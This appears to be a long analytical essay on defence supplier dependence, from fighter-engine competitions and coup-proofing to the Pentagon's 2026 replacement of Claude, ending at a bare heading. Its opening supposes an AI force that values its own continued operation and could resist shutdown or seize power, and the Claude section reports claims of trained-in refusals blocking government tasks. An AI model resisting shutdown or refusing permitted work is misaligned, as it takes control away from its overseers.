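The soldiers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model want income. They fear the army closing only because they expect to become civilians and earn less. The model also treats them as a single actor who decides for the whole army.

Much of this reasoning still applies if an AI force depends mainly on its developer, because a company also has future income to lose. But the company would be much less able than an army to seize the government, so if the government announced too early that it was ending the contract, the company would be more likely to raise its prices or withdraw staff than to attempt a coup.

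The reasoning is much weaker if the AI system itself can refuse orders. A government cannot buy its loyalty with a salary unless the system wants something money can buy, and a system that has been switched off cannot find other work. If it valued its continued operation as a soldier values pay, and being switched off left it with nothing, *a* would be zero and *w*/(*w* − *a*) would be 1 instead of 2. Both thresholds would halve, to about 0.11 in a safe country and 0.21 under a ten-year threat. The government could offer to store the system and run it again later, which would cost far less than military pensions, but it could also delete the stored copy once the danger had passed.

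The danger of a coup also depends on how long the armed force has to act. Soldiers in the basic model have a year before the government can disband them. A reliable off switch would cut that to seconds and largely remove the danger, even if the system could expect little future reward. If the switch were unreliable, the government would have to worry about what the system might do before anyone repaired the switch.

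The assumption of a single actor may fit an AI force better than a human one. Emperor Ferdinand could win over Wallenstein's generals, but a force run by thousands of copies of one model might have no subordinates who could be won over. Copies with different instructions or information could still disagree, however.

Finally, these models rely on soldiers having something to fear from the enemy. A general who loses a war may lose his army or his life, but an invader could capture an AI system and use it. Unless the system had some reason to mind being captured, a foreign threat would make the government more dependent on it without making the system more loyal.

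## What a second supplier or a rival force achieves

A government that cannot be sure of its provider can try to depend on it less. When buying weapons, it usually does this by paying a second company to make the same weapon or a different one that does the same job. Rulers who fear their own army have often raised a second armed force to check it.

### How a second source changes the bargain

In the earlier bargaining example, a government with no reserve and a two-year wait for a substitute faced a demand of 130. Suppose a second company already does 30 per cent of the work and could take over the rest in six months, at a switching cost of 10. The break-up cost, D, falls from 280 to 52, and the demand falls to 16. In a crisis that makes protection five times as valuable, the provider could demand 100, down from 610 without the second company.

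This protection costs money because two production lines cost more than one. *Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a weapon's developer making the first batch under a contract, then bidding against a second source to make the rest. In the model, costs fall with experience, the two sides have different information about costs, and the government can buy a different, more expensive weapon instead.

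Suppose any company's first missile costs $1 million, and each doubling of its total output cuts the unit cost by 10 per cent. The developer has made 100 missiles for $58 million, and the government wants 300 more. The developer can make these for $131 million, while a second supplier starting from scratch would need $148 million. The developer therefore wins by bidding just under $148 million. The second supplier never builds a missile, but its bid limits the price. Without that bid, the developer could have charged almost as much as the more expensive weapon costs. The developer cannot raise the limit by exaggerating its own costs, because it does not control the second supplier's bid.

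The government could make the contest closer by giving each company half of the first batch. That batch would cost $64 million, but either company could then make the remaining 300 missiles for $137 million. If the government pays only the production cost of the first batch, its total bill falls from $206 million to $201 million. This saving would disappear if a second set of factory tools cost more than $5 million.

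A government can sometimes get similar protection without a formal second supplier. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, notes that a military service can respond to a high price by buying more of a different system that does nearly the same job. This implicit competition is much more common than a formal contest between two such systems.

### Why a monopolist might invite a competitor

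A company with no rivals may gain by creating one. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, consider customers who must spend money before they can use a new product, and who may stay away because they expect the seller to raise its price afterwards.

Suppose a customer must pay 30 for launchers and training before it can use a missile. The missiles will then be worth 100 to it, and they cost 40 to make. Once the customer has bought the launchers, the maker can charge almost 100, so a customer who foresees this buys nothing. But if the maker first licenses a second company to produce the missile, competition should push the price down towards 40. The customer now expects to gain 30 and will pay most of that to join the programme, so the maker earns nearly 30 instead of nothing.

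Farrell and Gallini find that a seller gains from this commitment only when setup costs are large. When setup costs are small, the seller can usually earn as much without it, for instance by offering an introductory discount like the one in Farrell and Klemperer's model. A discount bigger than the first bill would be harder to offer, because the seller would be paying people to become customers.

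A second supplier that needs a licence from the first protects the buyer only while the licence lasts. IBM wanted a second source for the processors in its personal computers, and in 1982 Intel agreed to let AMD make them. By 1985, when Intel launched its 386 processor, a great deal of software ran only on Intel's designs, and Intel did not let AMD make the new chip.

### The fighter-engine contest

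In the late 1970s the US Air Force depended on Pratt & Whitney for the engines of its F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engines often stalled, and strikes at subcontractors in 1979 caused a shortage. Air Force generals believed that Pratt had agreed to split the cost of a new electronic control. After they obtained about $40 million from Congress for their share, the company told them the project would cost $100 million. Auditors later found that Pratt had charged $639 for a tube they valued at $12.

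The Air Force paid General Electric (GE) to adapt a bomber engine for fighters, and it began to benefit before GE had sold any of the adapted engines. In December 1982 Pratt & Whitney made an unsolicited offer of almost 2,300 engines at fixed prices, with guarantees it had refused to give in 1977 and 1978. The Air Force turned the offer down because it concluded that a real competition would bring even better terms.

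In 1983 the Air Force asked Pratt and GE to quote prices for a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the order. For anything less than the whole order, Pratt's warranty charge jumped to about three times what the Air Force expected repairs to cost. GE's warranty charge fell as its share fell. GE also offered to find and train other companies to make its spare parts, which is the kind of commitment that Farrell and Gallini describe.

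In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt. It had already ordered 120 from Pratt separately that year, so Pratt still supplied more in total. The Air Force repeated the contest each year, and by fiscal 1990 Pratt was ahead again, with 138 engines to GE's 93, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*.

*Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2007), GAO testimony to Congress, reports the savings that the Air Force calculated for the first four years. Compared with the programme's original estimate, the engines cost nearly 30 per cent less to buy, about 16 per cent less to run, and about 21 per cent less in total over their lifetime. The figures depend on that estimate because nobody could observe what Pratt would have charged without a rival. *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) adds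 that the Air Force mainly wanted more reliable engines, and got them.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) attributes the success partly to low technical risk, because both companies were modifying existing engines. GE's fighter engine also shared its core with the B-1 bomber's engine, which spread the overheads over a much larger business. A government that had to pay for a completely new engine would save less.

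GE's having its own design also helped. In the 1980s the Navy hired Pratt to build a GE engine from GE's drawings, and GE became somewhat more responsive. But officials told Sullivan's team that this arrangement worked less well because nobody was competing to improve the engine. A copy also has the same design faults as the original, so it protects a government against a strike or a price demand but not against a defect that grounds the whole fleet.

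GE and Pratt & Whitney were still competing in 2021, when GE won a $1.6 billion order for engines for the F-15EX, a new version of the F-15, as Breaking Defense reported in *General Electric bests Pratt & Whitney in $1.6B F-15EX engine competition* (2021).

### Missiles, and suppliers who share the market

Two suppliers may find it more profitable to share the orders than to compete for them. Suppose two companies can each make a missile for $1 million. The government wants 100 missiles, will pay up to $2 million each, and promises to buy 60 from the lower bidder and 40 from the other. A company that bids $2 million is sure of selling at least 40 missiles, for a profit of $40 million. It would earn about the same by selling 60 at $1.67 million each, so neither company has any reason to bid lower than that.

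| Share promised to the higher bidder | Lowest price worth bidding |
|---|---|
| None | $1.00 million |
| 25 per cent | $1.33 million |
| 40 per cent | $1.67 million |
| 50 per cent | $2.00 million |

This can happen even if the companies never talk to each other. If they bid against each other every year, each can also punish the other for a low bid by cutting its own price next time. The Air Force partly avoided the problem in 1984 by refusing to fix the shares in advance.

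A company that expects to lose the whole order may not bid. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* models this with entry costs and learning over two periods, and finds that splitting the order sometimes lowers the government's expected cost. A government may therefore have to accept somewhat higher prices now to have two bidders later.

*Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (Lyon, 2006) provides the best evidence on actual savings, following a set of American tactical missiles over time. The Pentagon more often used two suppliers after the first had quality problems, and where the two would have found it hard to collude. In a simple comparison, savings that came from the choice of missile could therefore appear to come from the second supplier. After correcting for this, Lyon found that having two suppliers reduced costs significantly.

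An earlier version of the study, *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, found savings for complex missiles by the seventh year of production but none for simple ones. To explain the difference, it draws on theory, which predicts that suppliers collude less easily when they are unsure of each other's costs, as they are with a new and sophisticated product. Pentagon policy since the early 1980s had favoured competition particularly for simpler technologies, the opposite of what this evidence supports.

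A rival may make a supplier cut its prices, but running two factories at half speed can cost the government more than it saves from those cuts. This could explain why two smaller studies from Virginia Tech seem to disagree. *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988) looked at five parts of the Sidewinder missile and found that the original supplier cut its prices faster once it had a rival. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) found that using two suppliers lost money on all four missile programmes it examined, in large part because of the effect of production rates on prices.

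### The second engine the F-35 never got

Congress told the Pentagon in the mid-1990s to make sure the future F-35 fighter had competing engines. Pratt & Whitney developed one, and GE and Rolls-Royce developed another that would fit the same aircraft. From 2006 the Pentagon tried to cancel the second engine to save money, but Congress kept paying for it. Gertler (2011), in *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, puts Congress's total funding for it through fiscal 2009 at about $2.5 billion.

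In testimony, Sullivan estimated that with Pratt alone, the remaining cost of developing, buying and maintaining the engines would be $53.4 billion in 2002 dollars. The table shows what a second supplier would add, in billions of dollars, depending on how the Pentagon divided the orders.

| | 70/30 split | 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the second engine's development | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Higher production costs because each company makes fewer | 2.1 | 3.0 |
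| Spares, training and repair depots | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Total | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Savings needed to break even | 10.3% | 12.3% |

The $4.5 billion is about 8 per cent of $53.4 billion, but the break-even figure is higher, mainly because the government would pay most of the extra cost early and collect the savings over decades. Since the F-16 contest had apparently saved about 21 per cent, GAO thought it reasonable to expect savings of at least 12 per cent. In 2010 GAO raised its estimate of the extra cost to between $4.5 billion and $5.7 billion, but the break-even range barely changed, at 10.1 to 12.6 per cent.

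Other analysts were much less hopeful. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Pentagon's cost analysts put the break-even point at 25 per cent, and that the Institute for Defense Analyses put it at 40 per cent for the purchase of the engines alone. Both thought the second engine was unlikely to save money unless the two companies also competed for maintenance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the competition would last. Maintenance made up $31.6 billion of GAO's total, so a competition that ended with production would miss most of the possible savings.

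The Pentagon ended the contract for the second engine in April 2011, mainly because it expected to need another $2.9 billion by 2016 to prepare the engine for competition. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) criticised the decision because the Pentagon had not fully compared the costs and benefits since 2007. The 2007 comparison slightly favoured a single supplier, and a partial update in 2009 slightly favoured two. GE and Rolls-Royce offered to continue the work with their own money but gave up in December 2011.

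Most of this argument was about prices, but a second engine would also have been insurance. Two groups advising the Pentagon, in 1998 and 2002, expected only marginal savings but still recommended the engine because it would keep more aircraft ready and make the contractors more responsive. In July 2014 the Pentagon grounded every F-35 for nearly two weeks after one of Pratt's engines caught fire. A second engine would probably have kept part of the fleet flying. If Pratt ever demanded new terms during a war, a second engine would also reduce the break-up cost much more than it reduced the price in peacetime.

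### Rivalry between armed services

Armed forces can compete in a similar way. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, argues that the heads of the American services are hard to replace because each has decades of specialised knowledge, and that the law keeps other services out of much of each service's work. In Wood's account, the US Air Force neglected its promise to support ground troops until the Army began developing attack helicopters. The Air Force then produced the A-10 ground-attack aircraft and later kept it for fear of losing the mission.

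Wood chose cases that suit the argument, and warns that services with overlapping jobs may all ask for more money. Still, the case shows that a useful rival must be able to do some of the same work. The Army could take over some of the Air Force's work, so the government had an alternative. A palace guard may protect a ruler from the army, but it cannot hold a frontier, so the army can still bargain over the country's defence.

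### Rival forces and coups

Political scientists call it counterbalancing when a ruler keeps presidential guards, militarised police or other armed bodies outside the army's command. *Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin 2018) uses data on many countries and sixteen case studies to test how well this works. The data grew to cover 110 countries over fifty years and drew on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

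Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced their militaries with rival forces, but they were no less frequent. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin thinks rival forces help because members of a guard or militia expect a new military government to disband them, which gives them a reason to fight back. In the sixteen coup attempts De Bruin examined, twelve of which failed, this incentive mattered much more than the difficulty of plotting across several organisations.

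Creating a new force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year, probably because soldiers resent the new force and fear losing money and influence to it. New popular militias and intelligence services increased the risk, but De Bruin found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Leaders who create presidential guards can still be overthrown, as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana was in a 1966 coup.

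The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin could not rule out another explanation, that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, finds that dictators tend to add rival forces after a failed coup, though the effect is moderate. Kyzym argues that they choose that moment because the army is then less able to retaliate. If so, some of the new forces in De Bruin's data appeared at a relatively safe time, and a ruler who creates one at a less safe time might run a greater risk.

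Armed rivals also make a failed coup more violent. In the Dominican Republic, the coup of 1963 was bloodless, but the one in 1965 grew into a civil war. De Bruin finds that such escalation is more likely when a ruler has an armed counterweight. Gutmann, an economist who has also studied coups, doubts that counterbalancing is a good way to prevent them. Counterbalancing may still be worthwhile for a ruler who wants to survive the next coup attempt, but it is a poor way to keep the army content.

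### The Janissaries, 1793–1826

The Janissaries were the Ottoman sultan's standing infantry. By the late eighteenth century many of them worked as tradesmen and rarely trained, but they still drew pay and could bring down a government. They had helped depose several sultans and murdered one of them, Osman II, in 1622.

After losing territory to Russia, Sultan Selim III began building a separate European-style army in 1793, with its own treasury. He kept the Janissaries, but they could see that the new army might replace them. By 1806 it had more than 20,000 men, most of them in Anatolia. When Selim tried to extend it to the Balkans that year, local strongmen and Janissaries blocked his troops near Edirne. He withdrew them, which showed the Janissaries that he would back down.

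In May 1807 the auxiliary troops who guarded the forts on the Bosphorus mutinied when officials tried to make them wear the new army's uniforms. They marched into Istanbul, where Janissaries joined them. A minister who sympathised with the rebels kept the new army's soldiers near the capital in their barracks. Selim dissolved the new army to save his throne, but the rebels still deposed him.

Another attempt failed in 1808. The provincial commander Alemdar Mustafa Pasha put Mahmud II on the throne and created a similar force under an older name. The Janissaries rose within weeks, Alemdar died in the fighting, and Mahmud gave up the force. He survived largely because he had his brother killed, which left the Janissaries with no other adult prince to put in his place.

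Mahmud then waited almost eighteen years. He promoted Janissary officers loyal to him, exiled or killed troublesome ones, strengthened the artillery and won the support of senior clerics. In late May 1826 he announced a new body of trained infantry, but he drew its men from the Janissaries' own battalions and had their officers sign a document accepting it. The rest of the corps officially kept its place.

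Drill began on 12 June, and the Janissaries revolted on the night of 14 June. Mahmud's artillery shelled and burned their barracks the next day. Thousands probably died, though estimates differ widely. Mahmud abolished the corps within days. Historians disagree about whether he hoped to avoid a revolt or deliberately provoked one he was ready to crush.

### Acting before the replacement is ready

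The Janissaries had good reason to act early both times. Suppose a corps values its present position at 100, and its members would get pensions worth 30 if the government replaced them. A revolt today has a 60 per cent chance of success, and failure would leave them with nothing, so revolting is worth 60. Once the new force is ready, the chance will be only 10 per cent and a revolt will be worth 10, so the corps would accept the pensions instead. Revolting now is therefore worth twice as much to the corps as waiting.

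The government could promise pensions worth 60 to prevent this, but the corps, like the soldiers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, would expect it to break the promise later. Money or land given immediately is more convincing than a pension that depends on the government's continued gratitude.

Secrecy can partly replace compensation. If soldiers trust that they will receive pensions of 30, the government is safe as long as they learn of the plan only after their chance of success has fallen below 30 per cent. With pensions of 50, it can safely reveal the plan when that chance is just under 50 per cent. Selim's new army drilled openly for more than a decade while the Janissaries were still strong. Mahmud spent a similar time weakening them before he revealed their replacement, and then gave them less than three weeks to respond.

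A company that expects to lose its contract also acts early, but usually by less violent means. Pratt wrote to generals and cabinet members, lobbied Congress and tried to set prices that would rule out a shared order. It also offered guarantees it had previously refused. A government therefore often gains by letting a weapons maker know that a rival is coming, but an armed provider given the same warning may revolt, as the Janissaries did and as Wagner did in 2023.

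Destroying an old force quickly can also leave a ruler poorly protected. Mahmud escaped the Janissaries' hold over him when he destroyed them, but he had not yet trained enough infantry to replace them. Russia declared war in April 1828, and in August 1829 its troops took Edirne, about 240 kilometres from his capital.

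## How long the Pentagon took to replace one AI model

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced an AI model that its staff used every day. The switch took about seven months, and unlike Mahmud II, the Pentagon kept the old provider in service while it installed new ones. Militaries rarely change AI suppliers in public, so the case is a rare chance to measure the replacement time, T, and to see what goes into the switching cost, K.

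The model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) publicly known to run on those networks. It also ran inside Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps officers choose targets.

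Both sides had made specific investments. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a top-secret clearance and developed Claude Gov, a separate version of Claude for national-security users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. On the government's side, Maven relied on prompts and workflows (chains of automated tasks) that programmers had built with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, Air Force Times reported in March 2026.

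### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could pick a target and attack it on its own. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

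Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

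The Pentagon described the dispute as one about command, saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Thayer, a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, backed the government in court and defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). Thayer argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

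Amodei answered that the limits covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a say over operations beyond the two limits. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that he had no objection to the operation the executive had asked about.

If a contract bans autonomous weapons, a general knows in advance what he cannot do and can plan around the ban or buy something else. But if he has to call the company during a battle to ask for an exception, the company has a residual control right, meaning that it decides what happens in a case the contract did not settle. Anthropic may have meant its offer of exceptions as a concession, but the arrangement would have made commanders more dependent on the company.

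Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This would be odd for someone attempting a hold-up, because making it easier for the buyer to switch weakens a supplier's threat to leave.

### From refusal to removal

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to do so. Hegseth announced he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a legal category for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Two lawsuits proceeded during the removal.

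| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei refuses the Pentagon's terms | 0 |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban; OpenAI, a rival company, announces a deal for classified networks | 1 |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days | 7 |
| 26 March | A federal court in California blocks the ban but leaves the Pentagon free to change supplier | 28 |
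| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a second designation, under a different law | 41 |
| 1 September | The 180 days run out | 187 |
| 10 September | Michael says that about 90 per cent of the work has moved | 196 |
| 30 September | Michael's target for finishing | 216 |
| October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude | 217 or more |

In early June, more than three months after the ban, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon missed its own deadline by at least nine days, or by about a month if the replacement actually ended in October.

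The early estimates had varied widely because they covered different tasks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple, and the magazine estimated that it would take minutes. Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) compared the problem with telecoms and cloud computing, where removing a supplier on security grounds has taken months or years.

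Seven months is much less than Saunders estimated, but his figure was for an ordinary certification, and the Pentagon was in a hurry. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI also agreed to supply models for classified networks, so the government didn't have to spend time looking for a willing company. The estimates came partly from people who liked Claude and didn't want to lose it, and the reports of success came from the official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so both sources had a reason to slant their figures.

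### Why swapping the model was the quick part

A replacement had to pass security reviews before the Pentagon could use it on classified systems. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that changing software there can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. Cloud companies and the Pentagon also test each model's answers before approving it for operations.

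Replacing the model also affected the software built around it. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that programmers had built workflows with Claude Code, and one said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon had made AI agents to sift large amounts of data, and expected to lose them too. Staff cannot simply copy everything to a new model, because an instruction that works well with one model may produce poor results with another.

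People also had to learn the new model's faults, and the heaviest users of Claude had the most to relearn. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which questions it handles badly and which answers to check. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, because staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Some of the delay came from reluctance to make the change. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows, which would have added to the work of replacing it. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement. Contractors wondered whether to move fully to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Seven months is therefore longer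 than the job would have taken if everyone had wanted it done.

Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the ban, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Blocking a chatbot is easier than replacing it, and the health department was still telling staff to look for alternatives when it announced it would disable Claude. But the difference in speed suggests that the time needed to replace a model depends mainly on how much an organisation has built around it. The arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work.

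### Was the replacement finished, and was it as good?

On 10 September, Michael told journalists that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This would mean that replacing the model in Maven took four or five months at most.

Sources told the BBC, however, that Claude was still in Maven shortly before the Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using the model. If they were right, Maven took more than seven months to change and was among the last systems to do so. Both accounts could be true if only most of Maven's users had moved by the summer, but Michael said that "all" of them had.

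The new models also had to work as well as Claude. In March a contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that Grok was far faster than either. Neither man offered test results, but they could both be right, since the rival companies had released better models in between.

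Another official told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. This was mostly a complaint about GenAI.mil, which at the time could not connect to the official's inbox or build agents. The comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves, but it shows that a government can replace a model and still be able to do much less than an ordinary subscriber.

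### Why seven months did little damage

A seven-month gap would have been very serious if Claude had stopped working on the first day. The Iran war began the day after the ban, and Reuters' sources said the military kept using Claude during the war. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Amodei said he did not want troops to lose important tools during major combat.

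The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot shut Claude down, alter it or see what users ask it once it is running on Pentagon systems. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

In the bargaining model, an old copy that keeps running works like a reserve. Suppose, with the invented figures used earlier, that protection is worth 10 a month, switching costs 40 and replacement takes seven months. If the supplier could stop everything at once, the break-up cost would be 70 + 40 = 110. If the old copy kept supplying 90 per cent of its former value, it would be 7 + 40 = 47. On these figures, the copy would help the Pentagon more than halving the replacement time, which would reduce the break-up cost to 75.

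The copy loses value over time because Anthropic trains new models to replace old ones, and a government that has quarrelled with the company may not receive them. Michael said the leader in AI changes every month, or perhaps every week.

The people who described the migration gave no total for its cost, so the Pentagon's K is unknown. It included some lost work, as one official said that staff were using Microsoft Excel for searches of large datasets that Claude had previously handled. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products for the military. But part of this damage came from the breadth of Hegseth's ban, which covered companies' dealings with Anthropic even when they were unrelated to defence. The Pentagon could have changed models without causing that part of the damage.

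### Who held up whom?

By the economists' definition, the Pentagon looks more like the party attempting the hold-up, because it wanted new terms after Anthropic had spent 18 months on vetting and built a special version of its product. Anthropic's two limits were already in force when the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work, and the company was not asking for more money.

The Pentagon can reply that it was negotiating a new deployment, so the old terms did not have to apply. It can also say that a supplier with no competitor on classified networks can insist on limits that it would have to drop if it had several. Klein argued about Fisher Body that one side can profit by refusing to adapt when the other's needs change. But the Pentagon had alternatives, as Hegseth said in the meeting, which makes it harder to argue that it was locked in to Anthropic.

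Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president compel companies to fill government orders, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. He was therefore threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential.

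Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express doubts. In the bargaining model, such threats raise the supplier's loss, R. If the break-up cost is 47 and R is 20, the supplier could ask for an extra 13.5. If the government can raise R to 200 by punishing the supplier in the rest of its business, it can demand concessions worth 76.5.

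Anthropic still refused, although the formula predicts that it would give in. It told the court that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Refusing also had some commercial value, since more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the ban. But nobody could have counted on those sign-ups, and a company interested only in money would hardly have risked billions for them.

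The two sides kept bargaining in private. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe that Michael then regarded Anthropic as a likely saboteur, so the designation was either a bargaining tool or a punishment that the Pentagon was prepared to combine with a deal.

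### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the law allowed. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

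On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. He concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

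The rulings disagree less about the technology than they seem to. Lin considered whether Anthropic could remotely access a running system, which it could not, while Katsas considered whether a model's training might lead it to refuse a task, which requires no remote access. But at least one of the refusals had an ordinary explanation. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of its questions, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon can test a model for such refusals before relying on it, though no test covers every situation.

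The laws also differ. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case refers to "any person" and adds "or otherwise manipulate", which makes it easier to apply to an American company with a contract dispute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words describe different threats.

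Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, where her colleagues worried about the unpredictability of AI. That worry applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

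Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Lin expressly recognised the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier, and the litigation has not threatened it. The parties still dispute how far the government may punish the supplier it leaves. If the Washington ruling stands, the Pentagon can threaten any AI company that insists on limits with heavy losses. This would make hold-up by suppliers less likely, but it may discourage companies from spending 18 months on a clearance. Trade associations have told the California court that their members fear similar treatment.

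### Several suppliers, without Anthropic

In September, Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic. His main reason was that soldiers would have been stuck with that model if it had fallen behind its rivals. The Pentagon now uses models from several companies, and Michael said each has strengths for different missions.

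Changing suppliers has not entirely ended the original disagreement. OpenAI had sought similar protections against surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it amended its agreement after a public backlash. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A government that changes supplier to escape a condition may find that the next supplier's staff and customers want it too.

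The government still wants Anthropic's best work, so replacing Claude for one set of tasks evidently did not make the company unnecessary for others. In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. News reports cited in the California ruling said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defence Department, had begun deploying it. In early September the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described an administration that did not fully agree about the company.

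### Claude advised and did not command

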